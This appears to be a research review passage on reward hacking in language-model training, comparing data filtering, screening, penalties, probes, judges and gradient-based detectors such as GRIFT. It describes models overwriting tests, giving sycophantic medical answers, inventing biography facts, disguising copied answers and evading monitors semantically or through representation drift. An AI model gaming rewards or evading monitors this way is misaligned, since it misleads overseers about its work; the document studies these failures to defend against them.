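The filter checks the program, *a*, so it can keep examples in which test-focused reasoning leads to an honest program. Supervised training on these examples makes honest programs more likely after such reasoning, but it also makes the reasoning more common. Hacking rises if the second effect is larger.

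For example, suppose a model reasons about passing the tests on 10% of problems and hacks on half of those, for an overall hacking rate of 5%. After training, it reasons about the tests on 40% of problems and hacks on 30% of those. It now hacks less often when it reasons about the tests, but its overall hacking rate has risen to 12%.

The effect should reverse in a model that already thinks about the tests most of the time, since it has less of this habit to gain. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same data, re-contextualized training raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before training. In every model, it still led to more hacking than standard training.

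A commenter suggested that the filter might have caused the effect by removing the problems the model hacks most readily, leaving problems where it talked about hacking but had little opportunity to do it. Sampling ten solutions per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model hacked a problem 80% of the time, ten independent attempts would include at least one honest solution with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

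Undetected hacks are also unlikely to explain the effect. Azarbal and colleagues first saw it in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasoned about a problem and then chose between an honest program and a special-cased one. The researchers knew which option was the hack, so they didn't need a judge.

What the model learned from the reasoning is less certain. Turner argues that training reinforces the computations behind an answer, including the habit of considering a special case. Another commenter objected that gradient updates make whatever change raises the likelihood of the example's text, which need not reinforce the computation that originally produced it. Several commenters asked for a test that trains on the programs without the reasoning, which would help isolate the role of the written reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable.

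The experiment is also narrow, since it used supervised fine-tuning on one kind of programming task. Azarbal and colleagues say that re-contextualization is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The experiment does show that a correct label on the final answer is not enough to make an example harmless. Perfect-label screening failed for a different reason in Wong and colleagues' experiments, where the retained rollouts openly overwrote the test. The programs that Azarbal and colleagues retained were honest, so a broader label on the programs would have caught nothing.

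### Why the source of the examples matters

The contrast between standard and re-contextualized training has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model generates solutions to a problem and then trains on the honest ones, with the same prompt in both stages. At the first update, the average gradient is

E[∇ log π(o | q) | o is honest] = ∇ log P(honest | q)

The expectation is over the model's own honest responses o, and P(honest | q) is the total probability that the model responds honestly. Training therefore moves the model in the direction that raises this probability fastest. In the group of eight rollouts, suppressing failures made hacking more likely. This does not happen here, because imitation has no negative advantages.

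This guarantee holds only for the first small step on the problems in the dataset, and only if the model and prompt are the same in both stages. If the examples come from another model, or from the same model under a different prompt, training also moves the student towards whatever else was distinctive about the source, because the filter removes only the differences that its labels cover.

In Countdown-Code, a different model generated the solutions, but it did so from an ordinary task prompt, and only about 1.2% of the solutions that passed were hacks. The honest solutions probably reflected little tendency to hack, although Khalifa and colleagues did not analyse their reasoning. In the perfect-labels experiment, by contrast, every honest solution came from a model that had just been told to cheat if necessary.

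*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a similar pattern in data with no written reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced three sets of about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools. The first set included harmful actions, such as lowering the priority of another program's process. The second was a copy of the first with those actions removed, and the third was harmless from the start. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on each set and measured how often the resulting model leaked confidential information in a test scenario.

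| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, while writing harmless records from the start lowered the leaking rate by about nine percentage points. The model that wrote the records may also matter, since harmless records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to a rate of 11.0%, compared with 15.5% for those from Gemini. Dixit suggests that the choice of tools or the order of actions may pass on the tendency to leak, but did not test either explanation.

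These results are weaker evidence about reward hacking than they might appear from the table, because the test measured leaking and used a single prompt. Dixit also cut only the harmful steps out of the records and kept the rest, whereas dataset filtering deletes the whole example. Dixit's method is closer to deleting the hack from a solution and training on the reasoning that led to it.

In an extreme case, the examples contain nothing a filter could recognise. In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that appears unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment, in which a model told to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats as well.

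In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tendency to hack can spread this way. Their task was a chess game against a strong engine that the model could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board positions. They altered the internal activations of Qwen3.6-27B until it attempted to hack in every game. This teacher model then generated 100,000 number sequences, and they trained an unaltered copy on them.

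The student attempted to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from one altered in a random direction, did so in at most 7.3%. No training examples mentioned chess or cheating, so a filter for those topics would have removed nothing.

This kind of transfer appears to be fragile. Dubiński and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which conveys more about the teacher than the numbers it chose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a measurable effect in fewer than 20% of 25 runs meant to transfer simple preferences. Transfer also seems to depend largely on the teacher and student having the same base model. In earlier work that Dubiński and colleagues cite, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

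If subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, that may have helped the filter in Countdown-Code, where o4-mini taught Qwen and Llama models. In the perfect-labels experiment, however, GPT-4o-mini trained on its own solutions. Azarbal and colleagues accept that subliminal learning may have contributed there, since GPT-4o-mini showed the strongest effect. But if it does require a shared base model, it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same data also led to more hacking than standard training in other models.

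### Deleting only some of the hacks, or replacing them

Most filters miss some hacks. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested the effect of removing only some of the hacking examples. In one experiment, Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with an equal number of harmless examples. A judge then rated the model's answers to 150 new tasks for hacking on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the score from 20.9 to 63.5.

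Deleting a quarter of the hacks, 151 examples, changed the score by only 0.2 points. The deletion reduced the share of hacks only from 50% to about 43%, so the small change is consistent with the evidence from Countdown-Code that this share matters. The result is little evidence of what would happen if a filter removed nearly all the hacks from data in which they were rare.

Epifano also kept the same 151 prompts and replaced the hacks with honest answers. This lowered the hacking score by 21.0 points compared with deletion and improved the quality of the model's work by 14.7 points. The 21.0-point estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 34.0 points from three training runs, and it fell just short of the 21.3-point threshold Epifano had set in advance.

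He found the same difference in a larger set of experiments, where fine-tuning on bad medical advice caused the model to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. It gave such answers 28.5% of the time when all the bad advice was included, 26.3% when half of it was deleted, and 14.1% when that half was corrected instead.

Deleting a bad example doesn't show the model what to do instead, so the model has to learn the task from the remaining data. Adding correct answers to other medical questions partly made up for this. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added the same number of correct answers to new questions, the rate fell to 23.1%, compared with 26.8% for deletion alone and 19.5% for correcting the original answers.

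The source of the replacement may also matter. Epifano cites an experiment by Engels and Nanda on a Gemini model with three unwanted traits. For two of the traits, deleting the prompts linked to it had almost no effect, but keeping those prompts and taking the answers from a different teacher model removed the trait.

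## Dropping flagged rollouts during reinforcement learning

Screening filters rollouts during reinforcement learning, with a monitor checking new ones at every step. Wong and colleagues compared it with reward penalties, using monitors that varied widely in quality. Screening failed in some runs even with perfect labels, as much because of how a hack was defined as because of the method itself.

### Three tasks and a screening rule

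Wong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B throughout and ran each condition ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training problems. Besides the LeetCode task, they built two tasks with less clear-cut loopholes.

In the medical task, the model answers patients' questions from an online forum. Each prompt ends with a leading question whose suggested answer is right half the time. A language model grades the reply against a physician's and awards 1.0 if the two agree. A reply that contradicts the physician but agrees with the patient's suggestion earns 0.5. The hack is sycophancy, which here means endorsing a wrong suggestion. Agreeing with every patient would earn 0.75 on average. An honest model does better only if it is right more than three quarters of the time, ignoring honest mistakes that happen to match the patient's suggestion.

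In the biography task, the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. Other language models extract the factual claims and check them against Wikipedia. The reward combines a detail score for the number of claims, up to 15, a correctness score for the share that Wikipedia supports, and a score for writing quality. The model can exploit the detail score, which counts double. Fifteen invented claims earn the full detail score, so the model can gain more from inventing claims than it loses on correctness.

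In all three tasks, screening removes flagged rollouts from the advantage calculation and drops their policy-gradient terms. It keeps their KL terms so that the overall KL penalty stays comparable with runs that don't use screening.

In the programming task, Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked if hacks outnumber correct answers. They also count runs that degenerate, meaning the rate of correct answers falls below half the original model's. They measure the model's programming ability separately, on problems without the loophole.

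### Hacking with perfect labels

In the programming task, screening with perfect labels removed every rollout that met the definition of a hack, but hacking still emerged in four of the ten runs. The definition did not cover rollouts that overwrote the test but also solved the problem correctly, or rollouts that overwrote the test but failed even the model's own replacement. In a run that Wong and colleagues plot step by step, these two kinds eventually made up most of the rollouts left after screening.

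Wong and colleagues conclude that training promoted rollouts that overwrote the test, both correct solutions and failed attempts. The correct solutions still earned full reward. The failed attempts earned at most 0.5, the same as an honest failure that compiles, so their own reward doesn't explain why they became more common. They probably did so because rewarding the correct solutions had trained the model to overwrite the test.

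Screening with this label also makes overwriting the test look more successful than it is. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems whether or not it overwrites the test. Of 100 rollouts that overwrite it, 20 are correct, 70 are wrong but pass the replacement test, and 10 are wrong and fail it. The screen removes the 70 hacks, leaving 30 rollouts with an average reward of 2.5 points. Of 100 rollouts that leave the test alone, 20 are also correct, but all 80 failures stay in the batch, so the average reward is 1.1 points. In the data used for the update, rollouts that overwrite the test therefore have a success rate of 67%, compared with 20% for those that don't, even though overwriting did not help the model solve any more problems.

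A 3-point penalty with the same labels removes this advantage. The 70 hacks stay in the batch with 0.5 points each, so the 100 overwriting rollouts average 1.1 points, the same as the honest ones.

### Whether the label or the discarding was at fault

The four failures may have happened because the label was too narrow. A broader label could have covered every overwritten test. In an earlier forum post, *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda reported that the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of rollouts, so a broad label would at first remove about one rollout every four steps. It would discard many correct solutions only if overwriting had already spread to them.

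The other explanation is that discarding is too weak. Wong and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the model doesn't learn that the hack is the bad behaviour. The forum post supports this by comparing the penalty and screening with the same narrow labels. The penalty kept hacking at about 0%, with few or no increases during training. With screening, hacking ended at 0.9%, and attempts to overwrite the test kept growing. But each method had only three runs, which were half as long as the later ones.

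These explanations are compatible, since the label had a gap and the gap did less harm under the penalty than under screening. Discarding therefore needs a label that covers both hacks and the behaviour leading up to them. Wong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and in their later experiments they pair screening with a monitor that flags liberally, to catch many of the attempts as well as the hacks. This doesn't require knowing every precursor in advance, but it also discards many honest rollouts.

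### Screening and penalties with imperfect monitors

Developers rarely have perfect labels, so Wong and colleagues also tested a language-model judge, Qwen3-235B, and the probe trained on deception in unrelated tasks. The judge received a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Using either monitor to apply a penalty in the programming task gave limited protection. The models still hacked in most runs, and they solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

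A model can get past a probe by writing hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Training can also shift the model's internal activations so that the probe gives the same text a lower score than before, which is representation evasion. Wong and colleagues separate the two by running the probe on the same responses with the original model's activations and with the trained model's. The difference between the scores is the representation drift.

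Under a penalty, the model first evaded the probe semantically, by hacking in ways the probe already missed. Its representations drifted only after hacking had become common, with an average drift of −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drift therefore didn't start the outbreaks, but it made the hacks harder to detect once they had begun.

Screening with the probe prevented drift completely, but the model still learned hacks that the probe already missed. Screening likely prevented drift because it keeps the probe's output out of the reward, so the update no longer contrasts flagged rollouts with unflagged ones. But hacks that the probe misses still receive full reward. Ward and colleagues report a similar problem with penalties when some hacks are undetectable.

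Screening brought no benefit with judges. A judge reads only the response, so the model can't evade it by shifting its activations, and preventing that drift doesn't help. Judges still tend to miss particular kinds of hack, and screening doesn't correct that.

Preventing drift matters even in runs where the model never hacks. In one such run, with a penalty and a very sensitive probe, the probe initially flagged about 60% of rollouts, all of them wrongly, and by the end it flagged almost none. Wong and colleagues found that its recall on a fixed set of hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%. The run was a success judged by the model's outputs alone, but the probe would now miss about half of any later hacks.

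The model produced no hacks during this run, so the drift can't have come from training on many hacks, which might change how a model represents them even without pressure from the probe. That effect may still contribute in other runs, where drift appeared only after hacking was common.

A probe trained on the actual loophole did much better. Wong and colleagues collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them, and repeated the same runs with the probe as a penalty. Hacking didn't break out in any of them, and there was no drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but the average drift in those seven was −0.32, as large as with the ordinary probe. These runs used a somewhat easier set of problems. Few developers could afford to train a large model several times just to build a monitor for it.

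One advantage of screening over penalties is that wrong flags do less harm to learning. When a monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, screening only discards it, whereas a penalty trains the model against it. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties at the same monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But screening also let more hacking through. Across all levels of monitor accuracy, four screening runs ended with hacking rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

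The forum post also describes how heavy screening can make an outbreak of reward hacking worse. In one run, a judge eventually flagged nearly every rollout, and almost everything it left in the batch was a hack. This can happen even when a monitor is accurate, because once it removes most of a batch, the few hacks it misses have a large influence on the update, especially if the remaining honest attempts have mostly failed.

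### How strongly the monitor should act

Wong and colleagues rank screening and penalties by how much the monitor contributes to the training signal. They measure this by dividing the average size of the monitor's penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges. Screening is the weakest setting, a penalty applied only above a threshold is stronger, and a penalty proportional to the monitor's score is the strongest. Increasing the penalty or lowering the threshold also increases the monitor's contribution.

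The weakest penalties didn't reduce hacking at all. When the penalty was small or the monitor flagged few rollouts, the model learned the hack without first learning to evade the monitor, because hacking still increased its reward. Stronger signals suppressed hacking more, and hacking had a correlation of −0.65 with the monitor's share of the reward.

Stronger signals also produced more drift, but this relationship is weaker. The correlation is −0.24, meaning that the probe's scores fell further as its share of the reward grew. Squaring the two correlations shows that this share accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only about 6% of the variation in drift. The evidence that a strong signal suppresses hacking is therefore better than the evidence that it causes evasion.

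A very strong signal can also destroy the model's ability to do the task. With a proportional penalty at twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs degenerated. In a typical case, most of a group received penalties, many of them for honest code, while a few worthless responses escaped penalty because the monitor detected nothing suspicious in them. Those responses had the highest rewards in the group, so GRPO reinforced them. Degeneration was rare, at 12 of 670 training runs, but it shows that a low hacking rate doesn't guarantee a useful model.

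### Random errors and exploitable errors

To test how much a monitor's accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues randomly flipped some perfect labels to create monitors that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate but had no consistent weakness the model could learn to exploit. Used as penalties, the 90% and 70% monitors suppressed hacking and preserved what the model learned as well as or better than the probe and the judge, whose accuracy was similar or higher.

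We can extend their calculation of expected rewards to find the accuracy at which honesty starts to pay. Let a be the monitor's accuracy and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. With a 3-point penalty, a hack earns 3.5 − 3a on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a). The honest attempt earns more if

a > 1 − s/2

To make hacking the less profitable option, the monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate at a solve rate of 35%, and more than 90% accurate at the untrained model's rate of about 20%. A 90% monitor only just balances the two options at the start of training, which may be why the model still hacked in one of three runs with such a monitor, as the forum post reports. A 70% monitor leaves hacking more profitable at both solve rates, so expected rewards alone don't explain why it did as well as the realistic monitors.

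The realistic monitors' errors were systematic. Wong and colleagues used a language model to look for features of the responses that correlated with the judge's mistakes. Hacks that the judge missed were more likely to have certain superficial features that made them look legitimate, and several of these became much more common when the judge was part of training. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's accuracy, so no single one explains most of the misses.

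Accuracy measured before training also did not predict which judge would work best. On the programming benchmark, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1, a larger model, performed almost identically, each catching about 67% of hacks. But the trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3-235B was. More capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, though this pattern is tentative because only four judges were tested. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

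Adding a second judge may not solve the problem. In three runs where training had reduced the accuracy of the training judge, Qwen3-235B, by 43%, Wong and colleagues gave the same rollouts to three judges not used in training and found that their accuracy was also 30% to 34% lower. The judges apparently shared weaknesses, so both could mislead a developer who used one for training and another to check the result.

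### Redesigned monitors for medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, which had reduced hacking in the programming task. They also used a more capable judge and switched the probe from penalties to screening. The table gives the change in hacking compared with training without a monitor.

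| Task and monitor | Original design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | Down 22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | Down 23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | Down 86.2 points |

In the medical task, both redesigned monitors brought sycophancy down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe reduced medical accuracy by 1.2 points, and the judge had no effect on it. Wong and colleagues reversed the design changes one at a time and found that each had contributed, including the switch to screening.

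The medical probe achieved this by discarding many rollouts. On benchmark data, lowering its threshold raised recall from 18% to 75% but also raised the false-positive rate from 10.4% to 48.1%. If 64 of the 256 rollouts in a batch were sycophantic, the probe at the lower threshold would remove 48 of them and about 92 of the 192 honest ones, leaving fewer than half the batch. The small loss of accuracy suggests that training can tolerate discarding this many rollouts in a task where useful ones are common. It might not in the programming task, where correct solutions are scarce.

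Screening was less successful in the biography task. Without a monitor, the average detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 and correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. With the redesigned probe, detail ended at 0.88 and correctness at 0.11, so most of the hacking remained. Reversing the changes showed that screening and the easier prompts had made the probe slightly less effective. The probe's low recall during training, about 30%, may explain why, since a penalty discourages the hacks that the probe catches, while screening only discards them.

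Penalizing the rollouts that the judge flagged, instead of screening them out, solved most of the problem in the same task. Detail ended at 0.40 and correctness at 0.32, compared with 0.37 and 0.49 for training without the loophole. This required both the lower threshold and the more capable judge. The model stopped padding its biographies with invented facts, but it remained less accurate than a model trained without the incentive to invent them.

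Wong and colleagues measure performance on this task as the total of the scores, with detail counted once. By this measure, unmonitored models scored 1.46 and models trained with the best judge scored 1.25. The extra detail in the hacked biographies more than made up for their poor accuracy, so a lower total doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor made the model worse.

### Why the first results looked better

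Wong, Engels and Nanda were more optimistic in their December 2025 forum post. They concluded that screening and penalties with ground-truth labels both mitigated hacking. Models trained with either method even solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers, who couldn't explain it. The later experiments differ from theirs in several ways.

| | *Steering RL Training* | Wong and colleagues |
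|---|---|---|
| Runs per condition | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training data | Hacks of the same kind | Deception in unrelated tasks |
| What the judge knew | A description of test overwriting | A general description of hacking |
| Perfect-label screening | 0.9% hacking | Outbreaks in 4 of 10 runs |
| Probe penalty | No hacking | Most runs hacked |

For perfect-label screening, the number and length of the runs could explain the whole difference. If each run has a 40% chance of an outbreak, three runs will all avoid one about 22% of the time. The forum post also reports that attempts to overwrite the test were still increasing after 200 steps, which is an early sign of failure. Later outbreaks could have resulted from the same trend.

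The probe results changed mainly because the task became harder. The first probe was trained on hacks from the programming environment itself, including the test-overwriting loophole it was supposed to catch. The later probe was trained on other kinds of deception and had to detect the hack from those examples. When Wong and colleagues went back to training a probe on the actual loophole, it worked well again. Both sets of results show that a probe can suppress a known hack, and the later ones show that this success depended heavily on training the probe on that hack.

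Successive versions of the work also became more cautious. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version for ICLR 2026, describes such interventions in its abstract as a viable path toward controlling reward hacking. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Wong and colleagues reported that improved monitors cut hacking rates in the medical and biography tasks from 70–100% to zero. In the later abstract, they claim only a return to the levels before training, and only for some interventions. They add in the discussion that no method fully mitigated hacking without affecting performance.

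### How far the results extend

With four outbreaks in ten runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 12% to 74%. The result shows that perfect labels under this definition don't guarantee safety, but it gives only a rough idea of how often screening would fail.

All experiments used a single 4-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched off, so the monitors had no written reasoning (chain of thought) to inspect. Reasoning could give a monitor more evidence, but it could also help the model find loopholes or ways around the monitor. Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and that probes for them may be harder to train.

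The researchers also knew every loophole in advance, so they could label rollouts exactly and notice when hacking began. They used labelled examples from the tasks themselves to set the judges' and some of the probes' thresholds. A developer facing an unknown loophole would have no such labels and would have to choose a threshold without knowing how many hacks it would miss.

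## Choosing what to discard by its effect on the model

Most monitors judge a sample by what it contains. They do poorly when a hack looks like a legitimate solution, and even samples they correctly label as free of hacks can teach the model to hack. A developer can instead judge a sample by how training on it would change the model. Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT) groups responses by the direction each would move the model's parameters. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) trains two copies of an agent, one with a new experience and one without it, and checks which copy turns out better. Both methods discard whole samples and leave the gradients of the remaining samples unchanged.

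### Hacks that read like honest work

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy the number and write a plausible derivation around it. The researchers call this implicit reward hacking because the written reasoning never mentions the shortcut, which leaves a judge that reads the reasoning with little evidence of the hack.

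The TRACE detector assumes that copying an answer is easier than solving the problem. It cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each and records the average reward. A model that copies can give the rewarded answer almost immediately, whereas one that solves the problem usually needs most of its reasoning. TRACE plots reward against the share of reasoning used, and flags a response if the area under the curve is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

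*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that a model computes differently when it exploits a loophole, and that the difference shows up in the gradient even when the text looks normal.

### How GRIFT builds and sorts fingerprints

GRIFT takes a set of responses from one checkpoint of the model and first chooses which layers to examine. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the internal representation of every token. GRIFT picks the five layers where the representations change most, as measured by the lowest cosine similarity to the previous layer's representations, averaged over the dataset.

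It then attaches small adapters to those layers, freezes the rest of the model, and computes the gradient of the following loss with respect to the adapters' parameters:

L(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is token t of the response y. Reducing this loss makes the response more likely. The loss doesn't include the reward or the advantage, so its gradient is not the one GRPO would apply.

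A random projection compresses the gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. GRIFT then rescales the result to length 1 to get the response's fingerprint, which keeps the gradient's direction but not its size.

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the fingerprints into two groups. An expert then reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group to find out which one contains the hacks. In the experiments the expert was a language model, GPT-5.3, which wasn't told what the loophole was. The group with more honest-looking responses becomes the honest cluster.

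Finally, GRIFT scores every response by its distance from the two centres:

S = exp(−d_hack) / [exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest)]

Both distances are squared Euclidean. If a fingerprint's squared distance is 0.4 from the hacking centre and 0.9 from the honest one, the score is about 0.62. A score above 0.5 means the response is closer to the hacking centre.

### How well the fingerprints identify hacks

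Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. BigMath, the mathematics task, has the leaked ID numbers. In the programming task, built from the APPS dataset, the prompt includes a solution and an instruction not to cheat. AR-LSAT consists of multiple-choice logic questions, which the model can exploit by guessing.

For BigMath and APPS, the researchers labelled responses by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted a response as honest if the model still solved the problem, and as a hack if it succeeded only with the correct hint. AR-LSAT has no hint to replace, so they had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning was sound. A lucky guess or a right answer from faulty logic therefore counts as a hack there.

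The results use the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The text monitor in the comparison is a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters for programming and 72 billion otherwise.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | About 0.80 | About 0.60 | About 0.40 |
| APPS | About 0.80 | About 0.60 | About 0.10 |
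| BigMath, early in training | 0.67 to 0.77 | At most 0.53 | At most 0.43 |

GRIFT has the advantage of 32 expert-labeled examples, while the other two detectors use none. The scores are also less impressive than they look if F1 measures success at finding hacks, because hacks made up 78% of AR-LSAT responses by step 30 and 81% of APPS responses by step 300. At those rates, a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of almost 0.9.

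In the programming task at step 150, 55% of the responses in the honest cluster were honest by the wrong-hint test, compared with 8.5% in the hacking cluster. The fingerprints clearly carry information about hacking, but almost half of the responses in the supposedly honest cluster were hacks. GPT-5.3 correctly identified the more honest cluster but greatly overestimated how honest it was, judging every example it read from that cluster to be honest.

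Clustering also works poorly when one kind of response becomes rare. On BigMath, F1 fell from 0.67 at step 15 to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to K-means, which tends to produce groups of similar size. On AR-LSAT, a third group of fingerprints appeared by step 25, and forcing the responses into two groups made the detector less accurate. The researchers consider late detection less useful in practice, since a developer would want to intervene before hacking becomes widespread.

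TRACE does better in those later stages. Wang, Joshi and colleagues report an F1 near 1.0 on the same mathematics loophole, but they began measuring only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken that of a model trained without the loophole. Their test also included problems with no loophole. The two detectors may therefore suit different stages of training.

Simpler measures don't fully account for GRIFT's results. At step 10 on BigMath, GRIFT had an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for clustering the model's hidden representations and 0.58 for clustering text embeddings. Hacks and honest responses also had similar lengths.

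### Fine-tuning on the responses that GRIFT keeps

The researchers then used GRIFT to choose data for rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates many responses, the developer rejects some, and the model trains to imitate the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and stopped before hacking took over, at step 10 for BigMath and step 20 for APPS. From each checkpoint, they sampled responses to the whole training set and kept those with correct final answers. They then used GRIFT to remove suspected hacks and fine-tuned the checkpoint on the remaining responses. They used the same procedure for AR-LSAT.

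This is dataset filtering, applied to data the model generated partway through reinforcement learning. GRIFT uses gradients to sort the responses but doesn't change any reinforcement-learning update.

For comparison, the researchers filtered with TRACE, selected responses at random, or continued reinforcement learning. They also trained an oracle, a model that never had access to the loophole. AR-LSAT has no oracle because its loophole is the multiple-choice format itself. The table reports accuracy on the real task, measured by the wrong-hint test for BigMath and APPS and by ordinary test accuracy for AR-LSAT.

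| Training | BigMath | APPS | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | None |
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned, random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned, TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned, GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

GRIFT outperformed the other filters on all three tasks. It closed 37% of the gap between the checkpoint and the oracle on BigMath, leaving 11.3 points, and 22% on APPS, leaving 13.2 points. TRACE and random selection left the model worse on APPS than before fine-tuning, so imitating badly filtered successes can do harm.

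Most of the benefit on BigMath came from stopping early. The model filtered with GRIFT scored 31.4 points higher than the one that continued reinforcement learning, but the checkpoint already accounted for 24.8 of those points. To stop early, a developer has to notice hacking in time, which requires some detector that works during training.

The differences between filters are small for test sets of this size. GRIFT's lead over TRACE on BigMath is 2.1 points, or about nine problems out of 440, and its lead on AR-LSAT is about seven questions out of 230. Chance alone could produce either gap. GRIFT's consistent first place is better evidence for it than any one comparison.

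The filter also left many hacks in the data. On BigMath, 88% of the responses it kept passed the wrong-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE. The other 12% were presumably hacks, ten times the share that led to widespread hacking in Countdown-Code once reinforcement learning began. Wang, Pham and colleagues ended their experiment with fine-tuning, so they didn't test whether hacking would return if reinforcement learning resumed on the same task.

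Running GRIFT at every training step would be slow. Its reported average runtime is 2.8 minutes per sample with layer selection and 10.2 minutes without it. Wong and colleagues use 256 rollouts per training step, and scoring them one at a time at the faster rate would take about 12 hours.

### Selecting by gradient inside the training loop

A related method does discard samples during reinforcement learning. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compare each rollout with solutions that people prefer. Their method, Influence-Guided PPO, computes the average gradient for imitating those solutions and takes its dot product with the gradient of each rollout's training loss:

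score = g_rollout · g_trusted

A positive score means that a small update on the rollout also makes the trusted solutions more likely. The method discards rollouts with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. It needs only the trusted solutions, not a monitor.

Across five models, this raised exact-match accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by about 6 to 13 points over ordinary PPO. Shu and colleagues also report that unfaithful reasoning, in which a model reaches the right answer through flawed steps, became less common. But these are gains in general training quality, and none of the tasks had a planted loophole.

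The three-outcome toy policy from the worked example shows where the rule might fail. The trusted gradient here is the direction that raises the log-probability of honest success fastest. With the original probabilities (3/8 for hacking, 1/8 for success and 1/2 for failure), each hack scores −0.09, each failure +0.22 and the success +1.16, so the rule discards exactly the three hacks.

Now suppose the policy fails 80% of the time, hacks 15% and succeeds 5%. A hack with a positive advantage then has a positive score, about +0.47 per unit of advantage, so the rule keeps it. Reinforcing the hack and imitating the trusted solution both make failure less likely, and this shared effect outweighs the difference between them. In this toy example, the rule is least reliable on hard problems, where a new hack also receives its largest advantage.

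### Evidence against a stable gradient signature

GRIFT requires the gradients of hacks to differ consistently from those of honest responses. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested a similar assumption by planting a behaviour with a known cause. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short round of supervised training first introduced the association, and early in reinforcement learning some rollouts containing "QZXBT" received a bonus.

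The behaviour did depend on those rollouts, so an accurate attribution method had a real effect to detect. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, Nautiyal removed the boosted rollouts and retrained the model, and the rate of planted responses on test prompts fell by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing.

Gradient methods did not reliably find the planted behaviour. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone did about as well as methods that looked for the behaviour. For individual rollouts, Nautiyal compared each gradient with one for producing the planted word, and corrected for how probable the text already was under the model. In three training runs, a rollout with the behaviour scored higher than one without it from the same group 49%, 62% and 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. When he generated new responses from the second model,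 its result fell from 62% to 53%.

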